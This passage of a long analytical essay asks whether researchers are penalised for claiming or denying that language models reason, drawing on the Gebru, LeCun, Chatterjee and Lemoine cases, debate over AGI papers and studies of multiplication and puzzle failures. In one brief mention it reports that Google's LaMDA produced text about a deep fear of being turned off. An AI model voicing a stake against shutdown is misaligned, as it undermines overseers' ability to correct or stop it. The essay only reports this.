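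Merchant also questioned who benefits from such essays. Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* quotes him describing an "industry-led hype cycle" that would raise the value of AI companies before they went public. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so the companies did have a motive to overclaim, though a claim that suits Anthropic's investors can still be true.

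Gita Jackson, who wrote the Aftermath piece, was much ruder about Kagan-Kans's essay and told readers that they didn't have to read it. Jackson also argued that simple mathematics done billions of times is still simple mathematics. But three months later, a model that produces its text one simple prediction at a time solved the unit distance problem. One can dispute whether the model reasoned, but the simplicity of each step evidently didn't prevent it from solving the problem. Jackson's other argument was that chatbots often miscount the Rs in "strawberry". That test has more to do with spelling than with logic, because models read text in chunks of several letters.

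Of the replies, Catherine Bracy's is the most useful as evidence because it goes against her own side. She works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. She writes that many on the left believe chatbots only trick people into thinking they are intelligent, and that anyone working in left-wing AI policy "has to admit this sentiment is widespread". She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether the belief is true, since AI is already changing society. However, she is describing advocacy groups, which only partly overlap with university departments. She also published her dissent under her own name, apparently without fearing for her place in the coalition.

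### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Two prominent publications have claimed that models reason, or something close to it. Their reception can show how researchers react to the claim, which essays about academic culture can't.

In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites it as the explicit source of the claim that language models have a form of general intelligence. The team's evidence was that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

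The AI researcher François Chollet had already raised one objection to the method in 2019, when he argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. Bubeck's team tried to avoid this problem by inventing unusual tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams in scientific papers. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could check how new the tasks were to the model. Marcus made this point in an essay, asking in its title whether the paper marked "the End of Science".

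He also called the paper a press release posing as science. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University similarly told the New York Times that big companies were turning research papers into publicity. These objections concern motive, and they had some basis, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. A financial interest is a good reason to check a result, but not to think it false. The episode is little evidence of how universities treat their own staff, since Bubeck and his colleagues worked for a company.

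### Human-level intelligence in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further, arguing in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Leon Bergen is a linguist and Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, so three of the four come from disciplines that supposedly punish this opinion.

Chen and colleagues argue that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, and should judge machines the same way. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence in an article for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation, the second is expert work such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two, and that requiring the third would disqualify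 nearly all humans.

Most of the objections were to this argument. Responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin said that behaviour can't be enough to establish intelligence, because a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. If the table stored a reply to every possible message of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need 50,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table, but says this doesn't affect his point that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence.

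That seems correct as a point about concepts. It doesn't settle what language models are, because a model is far too small to be such a table and must produce its answers in some other way. Maudlin adds that models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Nature itself printed critical letters. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that we credit humans with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we have another explanation for models, which is that engineers built them to predict text. But knowing what a network learned to do doesn't tell us how it does it. Bergen concedes that "we do not understand why we were successful", and any reasoning would take place in the part nobody understands.

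Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus wrote the letter *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). Marcus introduced a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he complained that people confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

Other critics found faults in the reasoning. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then call it "anthropocentric bias" to point out that some of those tasks require a body. Will Conner thought they spent only a few lines dismissing a serious idea, that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals. Chen and colleagues had compared models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when someone asks. Conner would have sent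 a student back to do more work on that. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026), the philosopher of law Brian Leiter pointed out that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because models learn from written opinions and judges often act on reasons they don't write down.

Still others rejected the question. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, said that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so measuring a machine against one person is a mistake. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also objected more to the question than to the answer.

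The four academics drew fewer and milder personal attacks than one might expect. A commenter with a doctorate in AI wondered "what these people are smoking". Another guessed that they had chosen a broad definition because a narrower one would not have been worth a paper. Elisa Freschi called the article "self-aggrandising" and surprisingly thin for work by philosophers, but gave detailed reasons. Leiter, whose blog carried the first two remarks, had asked for arguments only, after one commenter answered with a bare yes and another with a bare no.

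Each side speculated about the other's motives. Belkin told his university that the subject is "emotionally charged" because it challenges human exceptionalism. A commenter on Daily Nous objected that people who talk of clearing away confusions and biases disparage everyone who disagrees.

The comment's supporters also wrote under their own names. Martin Peterson called it "pretty good and convincing", and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that its conclusion had been true for more than two years. Some of the critics used pseudonyms, among them "Student Philosopher". If agreeing with Chen and colleagues were the dangerous position, one would expect supporters rather than critics to use pseudonyms, although a handful of comments can't prove much.

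Nature had invited the comment, and the university published a long and flattering article about it. In the article, Chen praises the university for bringing the four together. Two of them are full professors and two are associate professors, so they may be safer than a doctoral student would be. No company backed them, which may be why their critics talked about money less than Bubeck's critics did.

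### Words for machines

What proponents experience as a taboo is partly a rule about vocabulary. Many scholars object to writing that a model "thinks", "knows" or "understands", much as McDermott objected to similar language about earlier programs.

Shardlow and Przybyła wrote *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) after Blake Lemoine, then at Google, suggested that the company's LaMDA model might be sentient. They see such claims as one result of a wider habit of describing models in human terms, in journalism and research papers. Their example is a model that answers "Manchester" when a user asks which city has the oldest train station. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, chooses a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. They argue that nothing in this procedure shows that the model knows what a train station is. That is true, but the description leaves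 out how the network computes the probabilities, and two networks that fit it could compute them in very different ways.

Psychologists have their own reason for caution. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest that current AI systems are "decoys". A researcher who substitutes a model for a human mind may take the model's success on a task as evidence of humanlike cognition. Claude's odd rule for the "middle" task in ConceptARC showed that this worry is reasonable.

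A third reason is political. An *Open Letter* from academics in the Netherlands refers to "so-called 'AI' technologies" and asks universities to reconsider their financial ties to AI companies. It also argues that using AI hinders learning and erodes critical thinking. More than 1,100 academics signed, according to Business of Tech (2025). A professor who believes that models reason could sign the letter in good conscience, although it is sometimes read as a rejection of machine intelligence. If anything, that professor has more reason to worry that students will rely on models to reason for them.

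On the other side, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that critics treat cognition as all or nothing. If a model fails at altered versions of a puzzle about what other people believe, they conclude that it has no grasp of other minds. Humans also vary in this ability, but nobody says that a person who does badly has none. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, the academics Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that anyone who calls models "just next-token predictors" must justify that claim too. Their paper appeared in an ACL publication, so the field's reviewers will at least sometimes accept the phrase "LLM cognition" in a title.

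Bender goes beyond avoiding human terms and suggests calling AI "mathy maths" or "SALAMI", short for a dry technical phrase about learning algorithms. She says that asking whether AI understands becomes obviously ridiculous when "AI" is replaced with "SALAMI". McDermott chose "G0034" because it suggests nothing, whereas "SALAMI" makes a program sound laughable before the reader has looked at what it does. Kagan-Kans points out that "Can mathy maths help us make better decisions?" is a sensible question, and that the answer is almost certainly yes.

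Reviewers are doing their job when they ask for evidence before an author writes "the model reasons". They are penalising a view if no evidence would satisfy them, or if they accept "the model merely retrieves" without evidence, even though it is also a claim about what happens inside the network.

### A penalty for using AI

People who believe that academics punish colleagues for praising AI sometimes cite experiments on a related question, whether people think less of workers who use AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four such experiments with more than 4,400 participants. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs and results.

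| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 497 | Imagined using an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work | AI group expected others to think them lazier, less competent and more replaceable |
| 1,215 | Rated fictional employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help | AI users seemed lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent |
| 1,718 | Hired a daily AI user or a non-user, with pay depending on the choice | Managers who didn't use AI favoured non-users, while frequent users leaned towards AI users |
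| 1,006 | Judged candidates for manual or digital tasks | The penalty vanished for digital tasks that suited AI |

The second experiment used 384 versions of the description, varying the employee's age, gender and occupation, and the penalty appeared regardless. In the third, the managers chose among real workers, drawn from another 801 people who had done a visual task and reported how often they used AI.

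Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, showed reviewers identical code, and those who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, found in 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people pay AI users, including real gig workers, less. The penalty for using AI is therefore well established, at least among strangers who know little else about the person. Reif told Dolan that it might be weaker between colleagues who know each other.

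*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) is only indirect evidence of a penalty for praising AI. It argues that AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, so observers infer that a worker who uses it has less of both. That can't be why an audience would think less of a linguist who says in a lecture that models reason, because she hasn't handed in any work that a machine might have done for her.

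The explanation assumes that AI is good at the work, since somebody who used a useless tool would deserve full credit for the result. Part of the penalty may therefore come from a high opinion of AI, the opposite of the attitude that Kagan-Kans and Kustov attribute to academics. In practice, people's use of AI also doesn't always match their beliefs about it. A sceptic may have a model write her code every day, and a philosopher who has never used a chatbot may be convinced that models reason.

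The two penalties could still be connected. Colleagues may suspect that someone who speaks well of models also lets them write her papers. *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part III* describes a "one-drop rule", under which any trace of AI taints a piece of work. Where people follow such a rule, suspicion alone could hurt her reputation. An experiment could separate the two penalties by asking academics to rate four descriptions of a professor, who does or doesn't use AI and thinks that models do or don't reason. If they rated the non-user lower when she believed that models reason, they would be penalizing the view itself.

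If the penalty for using AI extends to praising it, the penalty for praise should shrink as more academics use AI themselves, because frequent users in the experiments were less inclined to think other users lazy. *Inspired or entitled?* adds that once AI tools are standard practice, people can infer less about a colleague from her use of them.

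## Do industry researchers pay a price for saying that models do not reason?

In December 2020, Emily Bender gave a reporter a draft of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that four of the six authors, including Gebru, worked at Google, and that Bender asked the magazine not to name the other three for fear of repercussions. Bender, who had tenure, spoke openly and said, "I think this is underscoring the value of academic freedom."

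Tenure protects a professor's job whatever she concludes about language models. Company researchers have no equivalent, and their employers can penalize them for their views in several ways that universities mostly cannot.

### What a company controls

Google and Meta, among others, make researchers get internal approval before publishing a paper. The usual purpose is to protect trade secrets, but the approval process also lets managers stop a paper because they dislike its conclusion.

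Companies also decide who gets computing power. Fortune (2026) reported in January that even the largest AI companies complain that they lack the data centre capacity for open-ended research. A person Fortune (2026) quoted in August said that when something at Google underperforms, the usual response is a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A sceptic who thinks another approach would work better than language models needs many chips to prove it, and can't do so if managers refuse to provide them because the approach is unproven. University researchers have even less computing power, but they don't depend on a single employer that allocates it according to a product plan.

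A company can also put a researcher under a manager who holds the opposite view, or move her whole team to product work, while a university can't normally tell a professor to change her subject.

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, or company shares, which they earn over several years. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose all the equity they had earned, probably worth millions of dollars, if they didn't sign an agreement not to disclose information or criticise the company. Nordot reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the term existed, said OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity, and called the matter embarrassing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that within a week the company had released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

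No former employee seems to have said that this contract stopped them from discussing whether models reason. But someone with millions of dollars at stake might well have wondered whether saying "OpenAI's reasoning models don't reason" counted as criticism of the company, and people who stay quiet for that reason leave no record.

Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2025 after posting his personal ranking of models for writing code. He put xAI's unreleased Grok 3, marked "expected, tbd", below three OpenAI models. By his account, reported in Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird"* (2025), the company told him to delete the post or be fired because he had breached confidentiality by acknowledging that Grok 3 existed. Musk and xAI had already acknowledged Grok 3 in public, and Musk's only recorded comment on the case was "That's weird." De Kraker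 suspected that his managers might have disliked the ranking. If so, xAI penalised him for rating its model too low, though his post was about performance and made no claim about how the model worked.

### Two accounts of Timnit Gebru's departure

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper, which she and her co-authors had already submitted to a conference, but they disagree about nearly everything that happened after that.

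Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review before submitting. The reviewers concluded that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out relevant research, such as recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. In Dean's account, Gebru then said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. According to Data Center Dynamics, one was that Google identify everyone who had given feedback on the paper. Google refused and accepted her resignation.

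Gebru says she never resigned. According to Information Age, she wrote that she "had asked for simple conditions first" and had said she would reply after her holiday. Google cut off her email account before she returned. She says the company fired her over a message to an internal list for women and their allies, in which she accused it of claiming to support diversity without acting on it. She told Fortune (2020) that her managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

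There are good reasons to doubt that this was an ordinary quality check. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google AI researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references, and a group of dissenting employees said that Google's internal process had at first approved it. If Google held this paper to a standard it did not apply to others, that unequal scrutiny may be a sign of social pressure.

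But the pressure may have had nothing to do with reasoning. The omissions Dean complained about concerned energy use and bias, and he did not object to the claim that models string words together without reference to meaning. According to MIT Technology Review's summary of the draft, most AI researchers acknowledged that large language models didn't understand language, so there was little risk in saying so in 2020. Gebru may have lost her job because she criticised a profitable technology, criticised her managers, or set an ultimatum they didn't want to accept, but the public record is too thin to separate these reasons.

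More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. Some outside computer scientists also refused to review Google's AI papers until the company changed its position, VentureBeat (2020) reported. Their refusal penalized Google's authors regardless of the quality of their papers or their views on language models. Google may also have punished Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, for defending her colleague. Mitchell lost her job early in 2021 after speaking out about the case, according to CNN (2022).

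### "Strike a positive tone"

Later that December, reporters obtained internal messages about Google's treatment of other papers. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) described a "sensitive topics" review that employees said had begun in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

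One paper was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges. The draft had warned that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In a second paper, according to one source, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

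The third case is the most relevant to reasoning. Researchers had found that a language model could repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. Sceptics can use this finding, because a model that has stored so much text may sometimes answer from memory when it seems to reason. Google's review took more than 100 emails, and the authors removed a discussion of the legal risks. Google then published the finding. The reviewers' changes protected the company from lawsuits but left the evidence about what models do intact.

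Google declined to comment on the report. Earlier that month, Dean had said that the company was improving its review process and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Dave and Dastin's report documents interference with unwelcome results at Google, but it doesn't explain Gebru's departure, because they could not determine whether her paper had gone through the new review.

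### Secrecy at Google DeepMind

By 2025, the main worry at Google had shifted from bad publicity to competition. In April, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which now included much of Google's AI research, had made papers harder to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The company replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

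The scientists said DeepMind had held back research in which Google's models did worse than others. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the policy can't simply have been a way to make Google look better than its rivals.

Rules like these could remove evidence from both sides of the reasoning dispute. For example, DeepMind managers might hold back a paper showing that Gemini, Google's main language model, fails at a kind of logic puzzle when someone changes the wording, because the result would embarrass Google. They might also hold back a paper on a training method that makes Gemini much better at the same puzzles, because it would help OpenAI. Neither decision would punish anyone for an opinion about what models are doing.

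Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI systems, described the change first-hand. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had published his recent work only by forcing it through, regardless of the rules. He wanted papers written without "the puff of a PR release" or the hedging of a legal brief. He left for Anthropic after seven years. His complaint was about security research, and he chose not to publish the details. In the same post he said he didn't expect full AGI within two or three years, and he evidently saw no risk in telling his new employer so in public.

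### Yann LeCun leaves Meta

Yann LeCun's case comes closest to the one sceptics have in mind. He set up Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) in 2013 and later served as the company's chief AI scientist. He believes that language models will never reach human-level reasoning and planning. He prefers a "world model", a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the physical world. His version predicts a simplified description of the scene and leaves out details that nobody can predict, such as every droplet when a bottle falls and splashes.

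Meta was promoting the opposite idea, and in 2025 it committed further to it. After its language model Llama 4 disappointed, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun had reported to Meta's chief product officer but now reported to Wang, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025). Meta named someone else chief scientist of the new division.

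FAIR also lost some of its freedom. The Information reported that Meta had introduced an extra review of the lab's papers, and that LeCun talked to colleagues in September about possibly resigning as its chief scientist. According to Heise's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had stopped anyone from publishing. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year.

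Much of this looks like a dispute over strategy. Meta's leaders had decided to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and put money and people into the technology those companies were using. To test whether LeCun's opinions caused his budget cut, we could compare him with a FAIR researcher who also worked on world models but never criticised language models in public. If her budget shrank as much as his, his opinions did not cause the cut. No such comparison exists, but the squeeze extended well beyond him. Former employees had told Fortune earlier in the year that FAIR as a whole was "dying a slow death".

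People at Meta who believed in language models also lost standing when Llama 4 failed, if LeCun's account is right. He told the Financial Times, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its published results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's whole generative AI organisation.

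Wagner and Griffin's *Meta AI pioneer LeCun announces exit, plans new startup* cites people familiar with the company who said that several employees had tried to keep LeCun away from public speaking events. They did so because he no longer represented Meta's strategy and they didn't trust him to stay on message, including about language models. This fits the definition of social pressure, because the employees were reacting to his view and not to the evidence for it. The sanction was mild, and companies usually choose spokespeople who agree with them. Keeping him away still affects the public debate, since audiences at those events would have heard only the company's position.

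LeCun told the Financial Times he was "sure there's a lot of people at Meta, including perhaps Alex [Wang]", who would like him not to tell the world that language models are a "dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He was guessing at what his colleagues wanted, and did not say that anyone had ordered him to be quiet. He also said that staying at Meta had become "politically difficult".

His later explanations put less weight on his opinions. At a conference in Paris in 2026, he said that Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his research, but that the company had focused on catching up on language models. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he added that the early uses for world models were industrial, such as controlling factories and engines, which was an odd business for a company built to connect people. At another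 event, he mentioned the talk of restricting publications but said he was still on good terms with both men, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. He might have been diplomatic because Meta planned to become a partner of his new company, but his account fits what Meta did.

### Free to speak, and well funded

Writing about LeCun's exit in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2025) said that a leading scientist who thinks Big Tech is chasing the wrong breakthrough "probably won't last long" at a company trying to catch up with the herd.

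LeCun remained Meta's chief AI scientist for a long time while publicly doubting language models. In June 2023, he predicted that they would be a passing fad, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* from Paris, where Meta was presenting its latest AI work. In October 2024, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024) described him encouraging young graduates to look beyond them. He kept his position for more than a year after that.

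Leaving did not ruin LeCun either. By March 2026, his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, which makes the chips that most language models run on. AI investors will evidently put a great deal of money behind a dissenting view when a Turing Award winner holds it. A young engineer with the same doubts but no reputation could not have raised that money, and might have found it harder to ignore a new boss.

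Apple's researchers published sceptical results about reasoning models under the company's name in 2025. Apple had no leading language model of its own to defend, so the study is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would allow. But it shows that working for a large technology company doesn't in itself prevent researchers from publishing such results.

### The herd

LeCun's broader complaint is about companies rather than individual researchers. In a January 2026 New York Times interview, reprinted in DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’*, he described a "herd effect" that obliges all of Silicon Valley to pursue one approach and leaves little room for others. He called people who think larger language models will lead to superintelligence "LLM-pilled". He said companies hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk a different approach.

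Companies could refuse to fund dissenting researchers even if nobody is punishing dissent. If every company follows the same method and it stops working, none falls behind the others, but a company that tries something different falls behind if the method keeps working. An executive who thinks the method is as likely to stop working as to keep working therefore still has a reason to copy her rivals. She might even refuse to fund LeCun while agreeing with him in private.

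Companies may also be crowding into the same research because it works. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, told the New York Times that progress wasn't slowing and that language models kept getting better at new tasks. Subbarao Kambhampati agreed with LeCun that current technology offers no path to true intelligence, but said that it was increasingly useful for lucrative work such as programming, and that LeCun's newer methods were unproven. Four months later, a language model solved the unit distance problem, which gave companies another reason to continue with the same research.

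### Fired after disputing a claim about AI

The clearest documented case of a company firing someone who doubted its claims about AI involved chip design, not language models. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could plan the layout of computer chips faster and better than a human expert. A team led by Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, found that two methods based on basic software did better than the AI, one on a well-known test and the other on one of Google's own measures. Google refused to publish the team's paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and fired Chatterjee in March 2022.

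According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*, Google said it had dismissed him "with cause" but would not disclose the cause. Anna Goldie, who co-led the *Nature* study, said he had harassed her and her colleague Azalia Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied it. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022) also quotes an outside specialist, Patrick Madden, who said he had never seen a paper in this area without a good comparison point. A Google vice president replied that others had independently replicated the work and that Google used it in production.

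Chatterjee sued, and Google argued that this was a disagreement between scientists about how to design chips. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reports that a California judge, in a tentative ruling in July 2023, refused to dismiss his claims of wrongful termination and retaliation. The judge found his allegations sufficient for the case to continue but did not decide whether they were true. According to the court's summary, Chatterjee claims that Google fired him because he had threatened to tell the chief executive and the board that he suspected fraud. That threat is more serious for an employer than a sceptical paper, but a language model researcher who heard about the case could still reasonably conclude that disputing a colleague's celebrated result is risky.

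### Penalties for claiming too much

Google also dismissed Blake Lemoine, a software engineer whose claims about a language model went much further than the company's own. Lemoine exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA and became convinced that it was sentient. In one exchange, the model produced text about a deep fear of being turned off. He shared a document about LaMDA with Google's top executives in April 2022, and the company put him on leave in June and fired him in July.

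Google called Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded" but said it fired him for persistently breaking employment and data security rules, including the duty to protect product information. As with Gebru and Chatterjee, outsiders can't tell how much his opinion contributed to his firing. A claim about sentience is also quite different from a claim about reasoning. But if Gebru's departure is evidence that Google punishes employees for doubting its models, Lemoine's is evidence that it also punishes them for claiming too much. A simpler explanation for both is that Google's managers dislike public trouble about their products, whether an employee calls a model dangerous or sentient.

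One complaint about OpenAI is also hard to assign to either camp. In December 2025, four unnamed people told Wired that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* also reports the company's reply that it had only broadened the team's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that he was finding it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. A study predicting that AI will replace many workers implies that AI is good at their jobs, so if OpenAI held such studies back, it was withholding evidence that its models are capable.

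### What people who left in 2026 said

Many researchers changed employers in 2026, so anyone who had suffered for doubting language models had many chances to say so. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory were "suddenly" expected to build products. Nobody in Nolan's article mentions being penalized for a view about reasoning.

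The data company Zeki found that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore moved to other companies that build language models, so they were probably not leaving to escape pressure to believe in those models. Some did leave to try something else, including David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing program AlphaGo and started his own company with $1.1 billion from investors.

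Other employers want these researchers. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers choose between laboratories partly by whether the leaders share their beliefs, a choice that most employees don't have. Carlini called it a "huge privilege" to be able to leave a good job because he disagreed with the company's leaders. Before he joined Anthropic, he spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff, from the founders to junior researchers, and received assurances about his work. He didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

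## When a result is attacked, is it scrutiny or social pressure?

Critics of a published result usually argue in public, so outsiders can judge their criticism more easily than a dismissal at Google. A critic can attack the method, by arguing that the experiment doesn't support the conclusion, and only this kind of criticism can show that the result is wrong. She can also attack the authors' motives, by pointing out what they stand to gain, or attack the authors themselves.

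Two sceptical results and one enthusiastic one, all from between 2023 and 2025, show how these kinds of attack get mixed together.

### Multiplication

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine about a paper from late 2023 that showed the latest GPT models, which had seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. She didn't name the paper, but she almost certainly meant one that her group posted in May 2023 and presented at a major conference that December.

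*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on three kinds of problem that take many small steps: multiplication, a logic puzzle about which house has which owner and pet, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two that are next to each other. On products of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy on all three tasks fell to near zero as the problems grew.

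The team then tried to teach GPT-3 the skill by training it further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Adding the intermediate steps to the training examples did not fix this. Neither did continuing to train long after the model had stopped improving, which cost $50,000 for one run.

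The wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of 347 × 658 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so a model can learn to end its answer with a 6 without working out the rest. Dziri and colleagues concluded from this that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of following the procedure. They also argued that small errors build up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will complete 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time.

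Choi called the reactions "super-divisive". People who did no empirical research asked, "Did you do your experiments correctly?" She said this had never happened to her before, and that it was "almost as if I'd hurt their baby".

The questioners asked about method, and any scientist should be ready to answer that kind of question. More telling, Choi says her earlier papers had not prompted the same question. She was an established researcher who had won a MacArthur fellowship the year before, so inexperience doesn't explain the sudden doubt. But her earlier results may have surprised people less. GPT-4 had impressed almost everyone who tried it, and it's reasonable to ask more questions about a finding that conflicts with what one has seen. Choi doesn't identify the questioners, and she mentions no error that they found.

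A careful critic could have objected to the paper's broader claim that transformers (the type of network behind these models) "could be inherently limited" on complex problems of this kind. Experiments done mostly on three OpenAI models are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Choi wasn't put off, and said she really liked the people who reacted this way. She made the limits of language models her main subject in 2024. Then she found herself "becoming the negative naysayer", and turned to other problems because she didn't want that to be all she did. She describes no lost grant or job, and the decision was hers. But if people who document models' failures get tired of being known for it, fewer of them will keep studying those failures.

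The 59% figure is for GPT-4 in 2023. Nobody seems to have published results from the same test for the models of late 2026, which can solve research problems in mathematics.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, drew much more attention (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to avoid the standard mathematics benchmarks, because a model may have seen the answers during training, so they used four puzzles instead. Each puzzle can be made harder without changing its rules, and a simple program can check every move.

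The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Two disks take three moves: the small one goes to the middle peg, the large one to the third, and the small one on top of it. Three disks take seven moves, because the player needs three to get the two smaller disks onto the middle peg, one to move the largest, and three more to put the smaller ones on top of it. The procedure doesn't get more complicated as disks are added, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

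In the checkers puzzle, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding into a single gap or jumping over each other. With *n* pieces of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In the river puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is to rearrange stacks of blocks.

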